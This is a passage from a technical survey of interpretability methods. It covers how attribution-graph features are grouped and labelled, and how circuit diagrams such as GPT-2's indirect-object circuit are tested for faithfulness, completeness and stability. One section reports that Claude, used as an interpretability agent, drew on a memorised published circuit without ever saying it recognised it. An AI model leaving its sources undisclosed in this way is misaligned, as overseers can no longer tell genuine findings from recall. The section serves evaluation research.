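Other labels would fit the same arrows. If the group were called "southern states", a reader would expect it to be active for a question about Atlanta too. If it were called "places in Texas", a reader might think it only responds to Dallas and plays no part in working out the state. These labels imply different accounts of how the model reaches "Austin", and the graph for a single prompt isn't enough to choose between them.

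A label may also hold for only one prompt. Birardi and Paulo (2026) note in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* that Lindsey and colleagues kept some features with several meanings in a supernode because one of those meanings suited the prompt. That is reasonable, but the label may not fit the same feature in another graph.

People also disagree about how many features to include. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a human annotation on Neuronpedia puts 21 features into five groups, while Birardi and Paulo's program puts 458 into eight.

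### Clustering by inputs and outputs

Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *ADAG* (2026) that the usual evidence is too local. Readers assume that a highlighted word and the words just before it explain why the feature was active. To test this, they took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly, and traced the activation back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the activation came from tokens further back.

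A neuron can also affect predictions at later positions in the text. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was active at an earlier position. Looking only at what a neuron promotes where it is active would miss these effects.

ADAG is a program that uses an attribution profile instead. For a neuron with activation m on a given prompt, the profile consists of two lists:

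input score of token i = x_i · ∂m/∂x_i

output score of candidate j = m × ∂z_j/∂m

Here x_i is the vector that encodes token i, z_j is the logit of one of the likely next tokens, and the ∂ terms are gradients. The first list shows which words caused the neuron's activation, however far away they are. The second shows which answers the neuron promotes or suppresses.

ADAG groups two neurons if both lists are similar. It computes a cosine similarity for each pair of lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It then replaces negative values with zero and combines the input similarity a with the output similarity b:

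similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9. If their effects on the output are fairly similar, with b = 0.6, their combined score is 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, with b = −0.5, the score is 0. A plain average would give 0.2 in the second case and might put the neurons in the same group, where their effects would partly cancel.

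The program averages the result over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, and a clustering algorithm divides the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and Arora and colleagues chose 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. Almost no pairs of neurons within these groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a standard clustering method.

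The groups still aren't sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which compares each neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many neurons could probably fit in more than one group.

#### Scoring a description by prediction

To label a group, one language model reads the group's average profiles and writes several candidate descriptions. A second model tries to predict the real scores from only a description and the prompts. ADAG rates each description by the correlation between the predicted and real scores. It keeps the best description of the inputs and the best description of the outputs, and a third model shortens the pair to a label of one to three words.

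Arora and colleagues compared this method with a human expert on eight groups that people had made by hand for the Dallas question in Llama. The expert saw the same information as the model. The table shows four of the groups and the mean of all eight:

| Group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
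| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The model's descriptions of inputs are about as good as people's, and its descriptions of outputs are clearly better. But each of the model's scores is for the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure, which gives the model an advantage. The judge is also a language model and may follow another model's wording more easily than a person's.

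These scores apply only to the full descriptions, not to the short labels a reader sees in the diagram. The labels are also inconsistent. The paper's appendix names just over half of the 64 groups twice, in tables of experimental results and in a full list, often in different words. One group is "western state capitals" in the tables and "Montana capitals" in the list. Another is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in the tables and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the list. A third is described as suppressing "southern capitals" in the tables and "major capitals" in the list. The two labels for each group refer to the same neurons, but they would give a reader different ideas of what those neurons do.

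Some of the longer descriptions are also odd. The description for the inputs of the "Dallas Texas" group gives "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" as examples. It beat the other candidates, so even the best available description can be partly wrong.

### Grouping written descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which a language model groups the features after reading a short description of each. They used GPT-5 mini for every step:

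1. For each feature, give the model five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Ask for a short description.
2. Show the model the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, together with the original prompt and its three most likely completions. Ask it to form and name groups.
3. Show it the remaining features in batches of 50, to add to existing groups or leave out.
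4. Ask it to merge duplicate groups, remove irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

The instructions contain many of the decisions that a human annotator would make. Features for a concept must stay separate from features that promote the word for it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" can't merge. Features for grammar and punctuation usually stay ungrouped. A name can have at most five words. Someone who prefers other conventions could change the instructions and get a different diagram from the same graph.

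A graph with about 80 features costs 3 to 6 cents to annotate, and one with about 585 costs 61 cents.

#### Comparison with human groups

The researchers tested the method on 15 graphs that people had already annotated for the *circuit-tracer* software. For every group, human or automated, a language model wrote a new description from the descriptions of its members, and the researchers scored these new descriptions instead of the human names. They gave another model two tests. In feature detection, it had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. In text detection, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated members of the group.

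| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automated, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not reported |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The first two rows compare groups of similar size. The automated groups do much better at feature detection, but the test favors them because it measures how well a description fits with the others in its group, and the method forms groups by comparing descriptions. People may have grouped features for reasons missing from the descriptions, such as their connections in the graph. The two are practically equal in text detection, which uses the original texts. The results therefore suggest that the automated groups are about as coherent as the human ones, but not that they are better.

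#### Finding the intermediate step

A more informative test used 100 questions about capital cities, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. For "The capital of the country containing Munich is", a good annotation should include a group for Germany. The method found the right group in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features that the method failed to group, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

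The correct name is known in advance here, so this tests naming as well as grouping. One weakness is that GPT-5 mini sees the prompt and has surely learned that Munich is in Germany. It is instructed to take names only from the descriptions, but it could still read "Germany" into vague evidence. Patel and colleagues therefore also changed the features' activations. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the group's activation raised it.

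Neurons were harder to group than transcoder features. With the same method and questions, GPT-5 mini grouped 60.2% of the transcoder features but only 21.6% of the neurons. For a question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont. Using neurons avoids the need to train a transcoder, but will probably leave many of the neurons unnamed.

The low cost also lets researchers search for interesting graphs. They annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a language model pick out ten, and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The graph has groups labeled as being about rivers, although the text never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which is consistent with those labels.

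#### Coherent but uninformative groups

The method did badly on arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts and got 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names were labels such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens".

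The groups still scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. Features that respond to the digit 4 form a coherent group, and "digit 4" describes it correctly, but a diagram made of such groups doesn't explain how the network adds. High scores on these tests are therefore no reason to think that a diagram shows the mechanism.

### Grouping by responses to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo collect new evidence for each graph instead of relying on texts from a large corpus. In their method, probe prompting, a language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them in a similar form. For the Dallas question, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The program records how strongly each feature responds at every word, and fixed rules then assign it a role and a name:

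| Response to the test prompts | Role | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest on the same content word almost every time | Detector for one word | That word, such as "Texas" |
| Strongest on several content words | Detector for a concept | The word with the strongest response |
| Strongest on words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Promotes an output | The nearby content word, such as "Say (Austin)" |
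| Spread across the whole prompt | Relationship | The strongest content word, such as "(containing) related" |

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. One feature in layer 20 shows why it helps to use several prompts when naming a feature. On the Dallas prompt, this feature responds weakly to "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. On the test prompts, it also responds to "the" and "as", and most strongly to a "the" just before "capital". The program names it "Say (capital)".

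This method lets a reader trace every name to a rule and a measurement, but the names can only be words that occur in the test prompts. A feature for southern states would probably be named "Texas" if none of the prompts mentioned another southern state. Birardi and Paulo also didn't measure how much the groups depend on the thresholds, which they adjusted by hand on a few trial graphs.

For the Dallas prompt, the 458 grouped features had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the 21 features that people had chosen. Higher scores are expected when a diagram keeps over 20 times as many features. Neither score depends on what the groups are named.

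#### Swapping one answer for another

A second experiment relies on the feature labels. Birardi and Paulo take two prompts, such as one about a city in Indiana and one about a city in Minnesota. While the model answers the Indiana prompt, they suppress the features labelled for Indiana and amplify those labelled for Minnesota. If the labels are right, the model should name Minnesota's capital.

Only the Dallas graph has a human annotation, so the comparison between automated and human groups always has Texas as the target. In tests starting from each of the other 49 states, the automated groups switched the answer to Austin 40 times and the human groups 38 times. Random features never did, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to labels, did so at most 6 times. The human groups did almost as well as the automated ones with no more than 21 features amplified,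 which supports using small, carefully chosen groups.

The researchers then tried every pair of states, and similar questions about the authors of books, the founders of companies and the painters of pictures:

| Questions | Pairs | Switched with labelled features | Switched with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
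| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the labelled sets, so neither the number of features nor their depth can explain the difference.

The success rates come from a lenient test, however. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, searched for an intervention strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any combination worked. Some combinations include the features for the answer itself, and amplifying "Say (Austin)" should make the model say "Austin" even if the group called "Texas" is misnamed. The result is therefore good evidence for the labels as a set, but weaker evidence that any particular label is right.

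For three of the four kinds of question, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but did not lead the model to any particular new answer. A drop in the original answer after suppressing "Texas" is therefore weak support for that name, much weaker than a switch to the answer the name predicts.

### When language models write and grade the labels

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) object that ADAG relies on language models both to write its labels and to score them. Two language models could share the same mistaken idea of what a feature is likely to mean, in which case neither would correct the other. Friedman and Song also note that Patel and colleagues start from automated descriptions, which earlier research found unreliable under intervention in some settings.

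The objection is only partly right about ADAG. Its second model has to predict numbers that come from inside Llama, and a plausible but false description should predict them badly. But the program scores a description on the same prompts that the first model used to write it, so a high score doesn't show that the description would hold for new prompts. The score also doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the neurons.

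Arora and colleagues tested the groups by setting them to zero. For the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the "capital city first token" group made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both changes fit the labels, and no language model was needed to judge the fit. But zeroing most of the other groups made little difference, so their names remain untested for this prompt.

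The results of a second experiment fit less well. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks which leftover pill to take. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. They divided the neurons involved into 20 groups and either set each group to zero or doubled its activation:

| Label | Harmful answers, set to zero | Harmful answers, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
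| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |

The first label passes the test, since removing a group that redirects the model to safety should make harmful answers more common. The other two groups clearly affect the behaviour, but their labels seem to fail the test and are probably wrong. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and strengthening "safety refusal trigger" more than doubled them. Doubling the strength of "safety refusal trigger" also made 24% of the answers incoherent, so part of its effect may be general disruption. Even so, its label would lead a reader to expect fewer harmful answers.

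Zeroing a group can thus show that the group matters, but the group's name passes a test only if the name predicts the direction of the change. The state swaps are the best answer to the objection so far, because the names determined which features to change and which new answer to expect. A language model wrote the test prompts, but the names came from fixed rules, and a swap counted as working based on the answers of the model being studied. But these experiments cover only short factual questions in one small model, and they can't confirm a label such as "rough size of the sum".

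Friedman and Song don't use written labels. They edit a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, compute attribution graphs before and after with the same transcoder, and look for features that appear or disappear. The top feature in the list of those that disappeared promotes French words and responds to a text about the "Grand Palais at Paris". One of the features that appeared promotes "Caesar" and "legion". Readers see this evidence directly and can name the features themselves.

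However, the edit makes the transcoder less accurate. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on edited prompts. The researchers also tested the top 5% of the selected features in the original model, across 24 edits. Activating the new features raised the new answer by 9.98 logits, compared with 5.90 for activating equally many of the graph's most influential features. Suppressing the old features worked about as well as suppressing the most influential ones. The method seems more useful for finding features of the new fact than of the old one, and someone still has to name the features before they can go in a diagram.

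## Checking a diagram against experiments

A diagram with accurate labels can still show the wrong parts of the network or connect the parts incorrectly. To check for these errors, researchers run the circuit without the rest of the model and compare its behavior with the full model's. The circuit for Mary and John in GPT-2 small is the best case to learn from, because several groups have tested it in different ways and got very different scores.

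### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference between the right and wrong names. They computed F(C) by mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit. K is any set of nodes the researcher removes from the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

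incompleteness score = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

minimality score of node v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A faithful circuit has a small gap between its behavior and the model's. A complete circuit has a small incompleteness score for every possible set of nodes K, so the circuit and the model still behave alike after a researcher removes K from both. In a minimal circuit, every node has a high minimality score for at least one K.

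Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, A and B, and either one alone gives the full logit difference of 4. A diagram with only A is perfectly faithful, since its gap is 0. But removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with a logit difference of 0 and the model with 4, so the incompleteness score is 4. A diagram with both routes is complete. Removing only A from it changes nothing, because B still gives the full 4, so a test that removed one node at a time would wrongly suggest that both routes are unnecessary. The minimality score avoids this mistake by letting the researcher remove B first, so that removing A then lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0.

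For the real circuit, the faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56. The 26 heads therefore achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers and some of the less certain heads. Going by the classes listed earlier, it has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. Its gap was only 0.1, so the smaller diagram would be better if judged on faithfulness alone.

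#### What the backup heads do to a test

The simpler circuit fails when the researcher removes the three Name Movers from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has no heads left to copy the name, but the model's logit difference falls by only 5% because the Backup Name Movers take over.

Path patching on the intact model had not picked out these backup heads because they do little of this work in a normal run. Any search that leaves the model intact can easily miss such heads. A diagram could leave them out if it only describes normal runs, but it needs them to predict what happens after an ablation.

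#### Searching for the worst case

Nobody can test every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads in turn, and ten subsets built by a greedy search, which picks nodes one by one to maximize the incompleteness score.

The 26-head circuit did well on the random subsets and the classes, where the simpler circuit did much worse. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. A high score is bad here, and the match with the faithfulness percentage is a coincidence. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of them. The simpler circuit had similarly large scores in this search. So the 26 heads are a more complete account than the 13, but the model still does something that the diagram doesn't show.

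In the minimality test, every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of K. Usually K was the rest of the head's class, but a few heads needed a more careful choice. The 1% threshold rules out heads that do nothing, but it is low, and some of the heads in the drawing contribute very little.

### Testing the arrows

All three criteria, as Wang and colleagues applied them, test a list of heads. Ablating the other heads leaves every connection among the 26 in place, including connections missing from the diagram, and the MLP layers keep running. Someone could redraw the arrows between the same heads, at the same positions, and still report 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit is a claim about edges but was tested mainly on its nodes.

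Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests the arrows too. The researcher writes the diagram as a precise hypothesis about which signals matter, and unfolds the network so that every path from input to output is separate. The researcher then replaces the signal on each path that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with the signal from a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still show the behaviour. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test often takes too much computation, as Miller and colleagues note.

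A member of the original team later used causal scrubbing to test the published diagram with boxes for classes of attention heads and separate arrows for queries, keys and values. That diagram leaves out the MLP layers, so the tester had to decide where signals could pass through them, and tried two settings.

In the more generous setting, every path in the circuit could run through any MLP layer. All attention heads were scrubbed except the circuit's own, each at the position and with the inputs shown in the diagram. This setting matches the original claim most closely, because the paper had treated MLP layers as black boxes.

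The stricter setting kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit. The Name Movers' keys and values came from the first MLP layer at the positions of the two names. Some paths carrying the words into the circuit could still pass through any head or MLP layer.

| Test | What stays connected | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation of the other heads | All 26 heads with each other, and all MLP layers | 87% |
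| Scrubbing, generous setting | The drawn arrows, through any MLP layer | 50%, standard deviation 57 points |
| Scrubbing, strict setting | Direct connections between heads | 22%, standard deviation 64 points |

The spread of scores is larger than the average score in both scrubbing tests. If the scores follow roughly a bell curve, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name the higher logit in about a fifth of cases in the generous setting and more than a third in the strict one. Some spread is unavoidable, because the intact model's own logit difference varies by about 40% from sentence to sentence, and replacing signals with ones from random sentences adds noise that replacing them with an average doesn't.

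These figures are compatible with the 87% because they test the arrows as well as the heads. The heads in the drawing can do most of the task if they may communicate freely, but only about half of it if they communicate only along the arrows, and much less if an arrow means a direct connection. A reader can rely on the 87% when choosing which heads to study, but should look at the other two figures before predicting the result of blocking one arrow.

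### How the choice of test changes the score

However, when Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit while keeping the drawn token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Restricting the signals to the drawn edges therefore doesn't lower the score by itself. The low scrubbing scores must depend on other details of that method, such as how it separates paths and where the replacement signals come from.

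They described an ablation test by six choices: the size of the nodes, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier circuit papers had all used different combinations. For the indirect object circuit, starting from Wang and colleagues' method, they found:

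| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from a single other sentence, not an average | Lower, clearly so only for nodes |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Use sentences where the subject's name comes first | Higher than where the right name comes first |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

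The last row concerns only the order of the arithmetic. In an invented example, the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.25 for the model, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Neither order is wrong, but readers can't tell which was used from a caption with only the word "faithfulness".

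Average scores also conceal variation between individual prompts. The middle half of the scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

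#### Different ablations, different circuits

Miller and colleagues argue that these disputes are about more than scoring, using a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because it was compiled from a program instead of trained. At each token, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only each token's position from that edge.

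Positions are the same for every input of the same length, so replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another input changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit under that test. Replacing the signal with zero destroys the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit for zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other search algorithms on this model. The algorithms replaced signals with those from other inputs, but Conmy and colleagues checked the results against the circuit for zero ablation, so all three algorithms seemed to miss edges. Miller and colleagues checked them against the circuit for replacement with signals from other inputs, and made all three algorithms work on edges. Each algorithm then recovered the circuit perfectly.

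Likewise, in the Mary and John example, mean ablation keeps the signal that some name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to also find the mechanism behind that signal. The metric and the threshold also change which parts appear in the diagram, as the ACDC runs showed.

Some choices about how to test a diagram have a right answer. If the diagram shows edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it shows token positions, the test should distinguish between positions. For other choices, researchers can only state what they did and show how much the score changes under the alternatives.

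### The circuit on altered prompts

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit itself on sentences where it should fail. Wang and colleagues had tested only the full model on such sentences. Adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink makes both names occur twice, so discarding the repeated name gives no clear answer. If another sentence about Mary is added, her name occurs most often, and a circuit that discards the most repeated name should answer "John".

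| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model performed worse, as expected from Wang and colleagues' account. But the circuit still output "Mary" with almost perfect accuracy on sentences it should not be able to solve.

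Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test. In the original diagram, the only route through the Duplicate Token Heads to the end of the sentence starts at the second "John", so the test ablates the same route from the second "Mary". With that competing signal removed, the heads that detect repeated names can detect only "John", which is always the wrong answer. The rest of the circuit then suppresses "John", which favors the correct answer, "Mary". In the full model, S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

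This never showed on the original sentences because they have only one repeated name. The 90% on those sentences could include some of the same help, but these experiments don't measure how much.

Nainani and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the altered sentences and found the same 26 heads. The circuit for two Marys needs 10 more edges, which carry information from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates, and the circuit for three needs 20. With these edges, the circuit's logit difference fell from 129% to 77% of the model's for two Marys, and from 259% to 78% for three. The lower scores are better because the circuits now get worse when the model does.

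The boxes in the original diagram therefore remain largely accurate for sentences other than those used to draw it, but the arrows depend on the prompt format. A diagram could show this with dashed arrows for routes that matter only when the second name is also repeated.

### Other diagrams that would also fit

Even if a diagram passes all these tests, another diagram with different nodes or labels might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

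Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas give the same outputs, but only a diagram of the upper one has a node for "both inputs are on". The two diagrams are therefore different accounts of how the network gets its answer.

The network has two hidden layers with three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues enumerated every subgraph, ran each as a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they searched for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 per subgraph, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

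They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate formulas and looking for places in the network where the intermediate steps could be. To test a placement, they changed an intermediate value in the formula, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the formula and the network gave the same output. Both formulas had placements that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

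Larger networks had more explanations. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with a formula. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity.

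A more realistic network, trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, was too big to search completely, so Méloux and colleagues searched only its last few layers. They found 3,209 valid circuits there, and any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of them.

#### How serious the problem is

The counts probably exaggerate the problem for someone drawing a real diagram. A subgraph counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers when run alone, which tests only faithfulness. Some of the 85 may contain a connection that a minimality check would remove. Others may be parallel routes like A and B above, which would both have to appear in one diagram to meet the completeness criterion. But most of the count comes from hundreds of readings of the same neurons, and these criteria can't be used to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the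 smallest circuit couldn't single out one explanation either.

It is also unclear how far this applies to language models, because the networks were tiny and the tasks artificial. Méloux and colleagues accept this limitation, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale needs to show why. That seems fair, given that the numbers went up as the networks got larger.

They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that a diagram can be useful without being the only correct one, as long as it predicts what the model will do and what happens when someone intervenes. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. By this standard, the Dallas diagram succeeds if swapping the "Texas" features for "California" ones makes the model output "Sacramento", even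 if some other grouping of the features would have predicted the same result.

The reply works for the interventions that researchers have tried. If two diagrams predict different results for some other intervention, running that experiment can decide between them, and it is more informative than repeating a test that both have passed. But in the XOR network, both formulas had already passed every test that intervened on their intermediate steps. Either formula predicts the results of those interventions, but neither can be called the way the network computes XOR. The caption of such a diagram should use "consistent with" instead of "the network computes".

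### Whether the circuit survives a change of examples

Rival diagrams can also come from the same algorithm. In 2025, Méloux and others found that just paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits found by EAP-IG, a widely used descendant of edge attribution patching. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes further work since Miller and colleagues' paper.

Anani and colleagues offer a remedy that works with any search algorithm:

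1. Take the set of examples and delete each one with a fixed probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each node or edge is in the circuit.
4. Keep a node or edge if it is almost always in, exclude it if it is almost always out, and abstain in all other cases.

The finished circuit contains only the parts that step 4 keeps. If τ is the share of runs that a decision needs, the decision provably stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

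r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down.

The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. In the experiments on images, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers a change to one example. Covering five changes with the same τ would require a p of about 0.89, so each search would use only about a ninth of the examples. That is feasible with large sets of examples, and Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes.

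On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the ordinary and certified circuits both gave the right name every time, but the certified one had 58% fewer edges. On the greater-than task, it had 75% fewer. This suggests that many edges in automatically found circuits are there because of the particular examples used to find them. The certified indirect object circuit still keeps 12.9% of the model's edges. If the graph is about as large as the one ACDC searched, that is more than 4,000 edges, far too many to draw.

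On a set of deliberately difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time, the ordinary circuits 60% and the certified circuits 94%. These figures need careful reading because each circuit belongs to one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get 100%. Circuits that beat the full model by this much also behave very differently from it, so they are not faithful by Wang and colleagues' definition. The certified circuits do seem to keep more sensible parts. The one for crocodiles kept neurons for teeth and dropped one for birds, which presumably responded to something else in the photographs.

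A certificate means that the same algorithm would keep the same parts if a few examples changed. An algorithm that makes the same mistake every time would also get a certificate. The certificate doesn't rule out a rival circuit of the kind Méloux and colleagues found, and it doesn't apply to the diagram's labels.

### Published circuits as answer keys

Researchers often judge a new method by whether it recovers a published circuit, as Conmy and colleagues did with the 26 heads. Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer shows that this test can mislead when the reference circuit comes from a different ablation than the one the new method uses. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found several other problems with the test in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

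Claude Opus 4.1 received the attention heads and MLP layers of published circuits for six tasks, including the indirect object and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small. Claude could run experiments and write new prompts, and had to explain each component and group components with similar roles. GPT-5 then compared the explanations with those in the original papers. The agreement was fairly high, though rarely perfect. A simpler version that got all its data at once and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well.

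Some of the disagreements came from errors in the answer key. One published circuit, for the indirect object task in a small model called Pythia-160M, includes a "previous-token head". When Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. A program that declined to call it a previous-token head would be correct but would be marked wrong. In another circuit, which tracks what is in which box, several heads in a large group didn't consistently behave as labeled.

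Agreement with the key can be misleading too. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect object circuit, without any experiments, it listed the classes of heads, their roles and most of the head numbers. It wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2, which Wang and colleagues don't list among the Duplicate Token Heads, in that class. During the task, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the circuit, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, so a reader of the output would probably not have noticed that Claude recognised it.

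To test how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed the experimental results with a scrambled version of the same data. Performance dropped sharply once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so Claude wasn't simply reciting. Scores barely changed when the share was lower. Claude may have read the pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

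Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't require a known correct answer. If two attention heads have the same role, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They tested every pair of heads in five of the circuits, with separate swaps for the weights that determine where a head attends and the weights that determine what it copies. They then calculated silhouette scores, which are higher when groups are more clearly separated.

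The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groups. So the boxes in published diagrams reflect something real about the heads, but their boundaries are not sharp. For a circuit that completes acronyms, the best automated grouping scored 0.30 and the published one 0.16. A published circuit is a reasonable comparison as long as a mismatch leads to a new experiment on the mismatched heads and isn't automatically counted as an error.

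### The checks in order

The cheap checks come first here, and there is little point in scrubbing the arrows of a circuit that can't do the task.

| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run the circuit alone, ablating whatever the drawing leaves out | The score is far below 100%, or far above it |
| Look at single prompts as well as the average | A good average made up of very high and very low scores |
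| Repeat with another reasonable ablation, set of reference inputs and way of averaging | The score moves enough to change the conclusion |
| Remove whole groups of nodes from both circuit and model | The model carries on and the circuit fails, so a backup or parallel route is missing |
| Remove each node, after first removing those that could replace it | Nothing changes, so the node doesn't belong |
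| Scrub every connection that isn't drawn | The behaviour collapses although the nodes passed, so arrows are missing or wrong |
| Change the prompt format | The model gets worse and the circuit doesn't, or the reverse |
| Search again with some examples deleted | Nodes or edges come and go |
| Write down a rival diagram and run an intervention on which the two disagree | The rival predicts the result better, or no such intervention exists |

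## Choosing a table, program or equation instead

A diagram of nodes and arrows is good at showing which parts of a network send information to which others. It is worse at showing the size of every effect, and its labels can only suggest the rule that the parts carry out together. Tables, programs and equations report these things more directly, but each leaves out something that a diagram would show.

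### Heatmaps and tables of heads

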